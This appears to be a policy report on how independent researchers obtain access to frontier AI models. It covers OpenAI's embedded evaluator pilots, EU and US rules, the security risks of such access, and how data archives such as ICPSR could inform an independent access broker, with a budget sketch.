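Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms of access. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing and provides equipment and desks, but Transluce accepts no fee. Transluce can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their unedited written reasoning, selected tests and records of earlier runs. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

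OpenAI can read the report in advance and ask for confidential information to be redacted. Its agreements also let it ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The committee will be the only body outside OpenAI's management to see some of the results, because Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI has not released. This restriction leaves a significant gap, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release.

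Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the team may explain the limits of its work in public. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo adds that OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. So if an employee warned Apollo about a safety problem that left no written trace, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

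Critics said this fell well short of what Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

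Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. If the report is right, Goodfire has shown some independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a conflict of interest.

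Short pilots create a milder conflict of interest. Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details. Nothing in the published terms lets OpenAI punish a critical report, but OpenAI can offer less access next time.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and look for ways to make them misbehave. Mozilla criticised the Act in 2024 for not setting minimum conditions for outside research. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly addresses this. Developers that sign it agree to use independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

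Signatories also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after a model's release, including access to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. But signing is voluntary, because a developer can show that it complies with the Act in other ways. Signatories must publish criteria for choosing evaluators, but they write the criteria and choose the evaluators themselves. Charnock and colleagues add that the code calls for "appropriate access" without specifying what that means in practice.

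Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the company less discretion. A national regulator vets the researchers and sends their request to the platform, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as threats to public health or elections. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request only if it lacks the data or if supplying them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They must also belong to a research organisation. Mozilla warns that this requirement could exclude people at groups that combine research with campaigning.

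The article covers platforms' data and was not written for AI models, but Mozilla thought it could apply to AI products that large platforms build into their services. Two European research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, tested this by asking Microsoft for data on how the public used its Copilot assistant. Such data could show what an assistant told people about an election, but it would not let a researcher fine-tune the underlying model or inspect its weights.

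American developers have mostly made voluntary commitments to outside evaluation. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A 2025 California law requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators in assessing a new model, but a developer could comply by reporting that it had used none.

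### Why developers hesitate

Hurel and colleagues group the risks of outside access into seven categories. An intruder might steal a model or an evaluator's login. Someone with enough access might reproduce the model's abilities, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. An evaluator might expose information by accident, or keep access after the work has ended. The risks depend on the level of access, so a developer has little reason to demand the same precautions from a student who sends prompts as from a team that handles model weights.

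Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole a key to its account for public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

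METR also limits what its own staff know. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about work on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. A small organisation can manage this for a few projects at a time. It would be harder for an intermediary with hundreds of users at different universities, most of whom would need much less sensitive access.

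### Proposals for an intermediary

Three proposals would change who arranges access, or at least its rules. Mozilla's plan for an independent body goes furthest, but Mozilla presented it as a long-term goal that would probably need legislation. Its other seven recommendations, such as subsidised credits and better appeals, were for developers to carry out themselves. A developer that already offers credits could adopt most of those without losing control over who studies its models, so it has little incentive to support an independent body.

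While American officials were planning a National AI Research Resource to supply academics with computing power, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane argued through GovAI, an AI governance research centre, that computing power alone would not be enough. Training a frontier model costs far more than most research teams could ever receive, they argued, and it would be cheaper for the public body to let many teams study the same trained model through a controlled interface. NSF announced a pilot of the resource in January 2024. A public body could run openly available models this way without anyone's permission, but it would need developers' cooperation to offer closed ones.

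Hurel and colleagues propose a more modest change. Their taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think-tank, was funded by Google and consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI developers. It recommended shared names for tiers of access, so that developers and evaluators would mean the same thing by "grey-box", and matched six types of access with suitable security measures. It also divided responsibility for those measures between developers and evaluators, and suggested limiting access to what each task needs and ending it when the task is done.

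Common tiers would save time on negotiations and make refusals easier to compare. If two developers claimed to offer the second tier, outsiders could check whether evaluators had received the same access. Some evaluators have begun to work this way. Transluce, for example, will use a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to describe the conditions it works under at OpenAI. But under the taskforce's plan each developer would still decide who got which tier, and the taskforce did not consider access for regulators.

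## Which archive features would work for model access

AI developers still decide who may study their most advanced models and on what terms. Archives have found several ways to limit an owner's control over access, but they developed these methods for files that cost little to copy and store. Some of the methods would work for AI models with small changes, while others depend on conditions that don't hold when a few companies own the models.

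### How a model differs from a dataset

An extra user adds little to an archive's costs, and the archive can keep an old survey for little more than the price of storage and an occasional change of file format. But a model needs computing power for every answer, and its developer also pays to keep it running between questions. Anthropic reports that the cost of keeping its models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

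Models also go out of date quickly. ICPSR's most downloaded study in fiscal 2024 was a survey of middle age from 1995–96. By contrast, OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months, according to a table in *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*. It acknowledges that when this happens, researchers lose models they need for long-running studies and comparisons.

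A handful of competing companies own the leading models. With five developers and 1,000 researchers, a broker would replace 5,000 possible agreements with 1,005, a much smaller reduction than an archive achieves with 50 data owners. If one developer left, the broker would lose a fifth of its suppliers, perhaps the one whose model researchers most wanted. Each developer would also worry that its secrets might reach a rival through the broker.

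Research on a model is often also research on the company that owns it. Findings from a household survey may embarrass a government but seldom the institute that collected the data. A study showing that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice reflects directly on the company that made it and could drive away customers. The company therefore has a stronger motive than the institute to choose who does the research.

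*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) describes the spread of AI models as permanent and irrevocable. UK Biobank can't recall every copy of its data either, but leaked health records expose the people in them, whereas anyone who holds a leaked model can use it for new work, including work its developer trained it to refuse.

Researchers can use both models and sensitive data without receiving a copy. SOMAR, ICPSR's archive of social media data, provides such access through a secure remote system, as ICPSR's *SOMAR Virtual Data Enclave (VDE)* explains. A developer could similarly let researchers question or even retrain a model while keeping the weights on its own servers. Mozilla describes a stricter version, in which researchers write their code using a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs it on the real model and data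 and returns the results.

### Dues and public grants

University dues work for ICPSR because members get data they would struggle to find elsewhere, and because serving one more user costs almost nothing. Neither condition fully holds for AI models. Anyone can buy ordinary access from a developer, so a broker would have to offer its members deeper access or a single vetting process that several developers accepted. Each extra user would also add computing costs, and under a flat fee a few heavy users could use up everyone's dues.

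The broker could charge a modest fee for vetting and support, and bill computing separately. ICPSR has adopted something similar for SOMAR. Its *SOMAR Newsletter* (2026) announced that each team would pay $371 a month to use the secure system, plus $1,000 for setup if the team was new. These fees would at least come from users, who have no reason to suppress findings. Free-riding would also be less of a problem than at ICPSR, since nobody could download the model without joining. But charging for use would hit researchers at poor universities hardest.

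Fixed-term public funding has lasted in Britain because the ESRC wanted researchers to use the data it paid for and kept renewing the award. Governments also want evidence about frontier models, and a public grant is the most likely way to make access free for many researchers. However, a six-year award would span four or five models if each lasted 16 months, as GPT-5 did, so a funder could not sensibly fix the computing budget at the start. It could instead guarantee the staff budget for six years and reset the computing budget every year.

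### An illustrative budget

Suppose a broker supports 300 three-year projects at a time and collects as much in dues as ICPSR forecast for fiscal 2026, about $4.9 million from 824 members, or $5,950 each. The dues assumption is generous, because ICPSR took more than 60 years to build its membership, and the broker would have to persuade universities to pay the same amount on top of their ICPSR dues.

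Several of the costs below come from Wallsten's budget for a proposed AI governance research institute, which would have 26 permanent staff and cost $11.6 million a year. The institute would not have access to developers' models, so its budget is a guide only to the cost of managers, junior researchers and offices.

| Yearly cost | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Management and administration | $3.0m | Wallsten's figures for eight staff and a board, with 25% added to salaries for benefits |
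| Twenty specialists | $3.0m | Assumed number, at $150,000 each, the top of Wallsten's range for junior researchers |
| Offices | $0.8m | Wallsten's estimate for about 25 people outside a major city |
| Secure workspaces | $1.4m | SOMAR's charges for 300 teams, with 100 new teams a year |
| Contingency | $0.8m | Wallsten's figure |
| Total before computing | $9.0m | |

The figure of 20 specialists is partly a guess. UK Biobank estimated that it would need more than 80 people to check exports from about 3,000 projects, which suggests about eight people for 300 projects. The other 12 would vet applicants, run the systems, deal with developers and help users. User support alone can be a lot of work. ICPSR handled more than 5,200 support requests between July 2024 and March 2025.

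Computing is the least certain cost. The lowest figure below, $1,000 per project, is the maximum OpenAI offers in research credits. The other two figures are assumptions, one for a project that runs large automated tests and the other for a project that repeatedly retrains a model.

| Computing per project, per year | Total computing | Whole budget | Gap after dues | Extra members needed at $5,950 |
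|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.3m | $9.3m | $4.4m | 740 |
| $20,000 | $6.0m | $15.0m | $10.1m | 1,700 |
| $100,000 | $30.0m | $39.0m | $34.1m | 5,700 |

Even with free computing, the broker would be $4.1 million short. In the middle case, it would need about three times as many members as ICPSR has. Larger members would help, since ICPSR's *Membership for US Nonprofits and International Institutions* lists fees for fiscal 2026 from $2,840 to $20,535. Closing the gap in the middle case would take about 490 institutions paying the top rate or nearly 3,600 paying the bottom rate.

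A public grant of $10.1 million a year would also close the gap. That is about a quarter more than the ESRC pays for the UK Data Service, and about the same as the budget of the former US AI Safety Institute, which Wallsten considers chronically underfunded. If each project used $100,000 of computing, the grant would have to be more than three times as large. These figures exclude insurance and the cost of keeping retired models running.

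Developers could donate computing, as some did for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource. According to Mozilla, OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. That amount would cover about a fifth of the computing bill in the middle case. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits. Anthropic also donated credits, but they could not be used for research on model safety. If a broker accepted such a condition, donors could rule out the research most likely to embarrass them.

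Wallsten proposes that developers pay for an independent institute through an endowment they can't take back. At a yearly payout of 5%, an endowment of $202 million would close the middle gap. Meta gave up control of a larger sum when it put $280 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts. But the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre that Wallsten takes as a model, hoped for a $300 million endowment and still runs recurring deficits 40 years later. An endowment would protect the broker's money but not its access to models, which developers could still refuse to supply.

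### Who would run it

ICPSR's elected council has influence because its members pay for the service, use it, and could move the collection to another university. A broker's members could also pay and vote, but their council would have no collection to move. University members would be more likely than a ministry to defend a researcher who had annoyed a developer. But they would also want to keep their own access, and might stop defending the researcher to protect it. ICPSR's council put other members' interests first when it let the Central Intelligence Agency's application lapse.

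The broker should therefore give decisions on individual projects to a separate panel whose members serve fixed terms. Wallsten's rules for an endowed institute would also suit the broker's board. Under them, donors would have no seats, no veto and no right to reclaim their money. Trustees would serve staggered terms, and the institute would publish its conflict-of-interest rules.

A treaty-like consortium works for CESSDA because each country brings its own archive and data, so the central office can stay small. Few countries have a leading AI developer, so most members of a similar consortium would bring money and researchers but no models. Still, no single government could redirect the consortium, and a developer would find it harder to pressure 22 governments than one university.

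The main objection is that it would take too long. CESSDA needed 11 years to go from Europe's list of priorities to its present legal form. Also, the countries that matter most might not join. Wallsten points out that the US and the UK refused to sign the declaration at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, for opposite reasons. A few governments could start without the rest, but at least one would need real influence over a leading developer.

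Universities and governments can also be unreliable hosts. The US government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and had changed its name and mission by June 2025. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, although philanthropists had given it millions of pounds. The university's philosophy faculty had stopped the institute from raising money in 2020 and later declined to renew staff contracts. The UK's AI Safety Institute continued to test models after the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, so Wallsten goes too far in counting it as a failure too.

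A broker with several payers could survive the loss of one, though the archives' record suggests that this is only partial protection. Income from members and other sponsors kept ICPSR in surplus when three federal agencies cancelled grants in 2025. But the Arts and Humanities Data Service lost both of its funders, one after the other, and the Oxford institute was closed by its university despite having several donors. The Roper Center survived a similar decision by the University of Connecticut because it was a separate corporation and could move to Cornell. A broker would need the same independence, with contracts in its own name, as well as several payers whose budgets were unlikely to fall together.

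### Vetting researchers and checking their results

Researchers swear secrecy to the US Census Bureau under a law that protects the people and businesses in its records. Swearing secrecy to an AI developer would instead protect the company they were studying, and might prevent them from warning the public about a danger they had found.

The threat of prison could still deter someone from stealing a model's weights, and suing the thief afterwards would not bring the weights back. But researchers who test safeguards already face legal risks. Mozilla found in 2024 that it was unclear how America's anti-hacking law applied to people who deliberately get a model to produce forbidden material. Only researchers with access to weights or similar secrets should therefore need sworn status. They should owe their duty to a public authority, and the law should let them report harm and protect them from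 prosecution for approved tests.

Statutory accreditation works in Britain because data owners recognise an independent authority's checks on researchers, even though the owners keep a veto. Most of those checks would suit model research, since a researcher's identity, training and record don't depend on whose model they study. But developers have no duty to recognise the checks unless a legislature creates one.

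A broker could begin without a new law. Mozilla cites a proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues for researchers to register their plans in advance. A developer that noticed someone asking for dangerous instructions could then check whether the request was part of an approved study. This might have helped the researchers who tested whether the image generator Midjourney would copy protected works. The company closed several of their accounts without a refund. A register would prevent some mistaken account closures, but strict entry criteria could exclude skilled testers who have no degree or university post.

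Output checking suits archives because most results are short tables and estimates that staff can check with simple rules. But a single project using a model might produce 100,000 exchanges. Reading each for one minute would take 1,667 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Most of this reading would be pointless for a public model, because any customer can get similar answers.

Checks on results make more sense when researchers can see a model's internal values or test an unreleased version. Mozilla cites research showing that a model's top layer could be identified from the probabilities it gives to possible words, so figures that look harmless can reveal part of a developer's design. The broker's staff should do the checking, using published grounds for withholding results, because a developer could remove criticism and call it a trade secret. They would also need software to flag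 risky results for a person to read.

Human checkers can sometimes release more than an automated system can. Researchers who use Meta's library of public posts through its programming interface can choose between SOMAR's secure system and Meta's own. According to Meta's *Secure computing platforms*, Meta's automated export releases code and charts but not tables or summary statistics, whereas SOMAR's staff can approve all four.

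Certification would depend on paid auditors, because a few competing brokers could not review each other as archives do. A good certificate could spare a broker a separate security inspection by every developer, but it would provide little evidence of neutrality unless the auditors also compared refusals and waiting times.

### If a developer refuses, delays or withdraws

Deposit mandates work when a funder has paid for the data and can withhold money from researchers who don't deposit them. Developers mostly pay for their own models, so research funders lack this leverage over them. Governments have some influence as customers and could make research access a condition of their contracts. Losing a contract would probably matter more to a developer than losing a final grant payment does to a professor. Any such rule should require developers to provide access rather than deposit the weights,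 because a deposit would create another copy for someone to steal.

The experience of SOMAR, ICPSR's social media archive, shows how an owner can weaken a broker without cutting off supply. Meta gave $1.3 million to help build the archive, according to University of Michigan's *U-M pairs with Meta to build social media data archive*. ICPSR took four to six weeks to review applications for Meta's library, according to Meta's *Get access*. Its reviews ended in December 2025, when applications moved to Meta's own portal and the French centre CASD began reviewing them. ICPSR announced the move without giving a reason.

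At about the same time, free computing ended on SOMAR's system, while Meta continued to offer it on its own system. A new two-year project would now pay $9,904 to use SOMAR. SOMAR still has advantages besides its checkers. If a post disappears from the library, researchers using SOMAR generally have up to 180 days to delete their copy, whereas Meta clears its system every month. Meta may have had good administrative reasons for taking over applications, but a model broker that only vetted applicants could lose that work just as quickly.

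A developer could also refuse to take part. Even Britain's AI Safety Institute failed to get early access to some models in 2024, despite the companies' promises, according to Mozilla. A broker could still buy ordinary access to the refusing company's released models. Mozilla prefers ordinary access for many safety tests anyway, because a special research version might differ from the one the public uses. The broker could also offer open models, but researchers can't use these to learn how the refusing company's model behaves.

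Publishing refusals would put some pressure on developers. If four of five companies took part, customers and politicians could ask the fifth to explain itself. The pressure would be weaker on a company whose model was so much better that customers would buy it regardless. If every developer refused to provide deeper access, only a legal duty would help.

Delay can do almost as much damage as refusal. If a model is available for 16 months, and approval takes six months and legal agreements another three, a researcher has only seven months left to use it. A broker could avoid much of this delay by vetting researchers and agreeing a standard contract before the model's release. The contract could set a deadline for each request and require the developer to keep the model available one extra day for each day it was late.

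AI companies give different amounts of notice before withdrawing a model. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down one of its image models that December. That is about six months' notice, roughly what a British depositor must give before withdrawing data. Anthropic's minimum is about two months, but the company has committed to preserving models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again. It chose Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, as the first model to keep available after retirement.

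The main obstacle to keeping old models available is the cost of running them. A broker could ask each developer to bring back a retired model for one month a year so that researchers could repeat earlier tests. If costs are proportional to running time, this would cost about a twelfth as much as keeping the model available all year. An independent body could hold a copy of the weights in case the developer failed, although that copy would also need protection from theft.

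An archive can plan to hand its files to a successor, but a broker's successor would need every developer's consent. Each contract should therefore name a successor and require the developer to accept it if the broker closes. Even then, the successor could not give researchers a model that no longer ran. The broker could still pass on a record of each study, including the prompts, the model's answers, the code and details of the exact model version tested. Other researchers could use this record to check the original analysis, and an ordinary data archive could preserve it.
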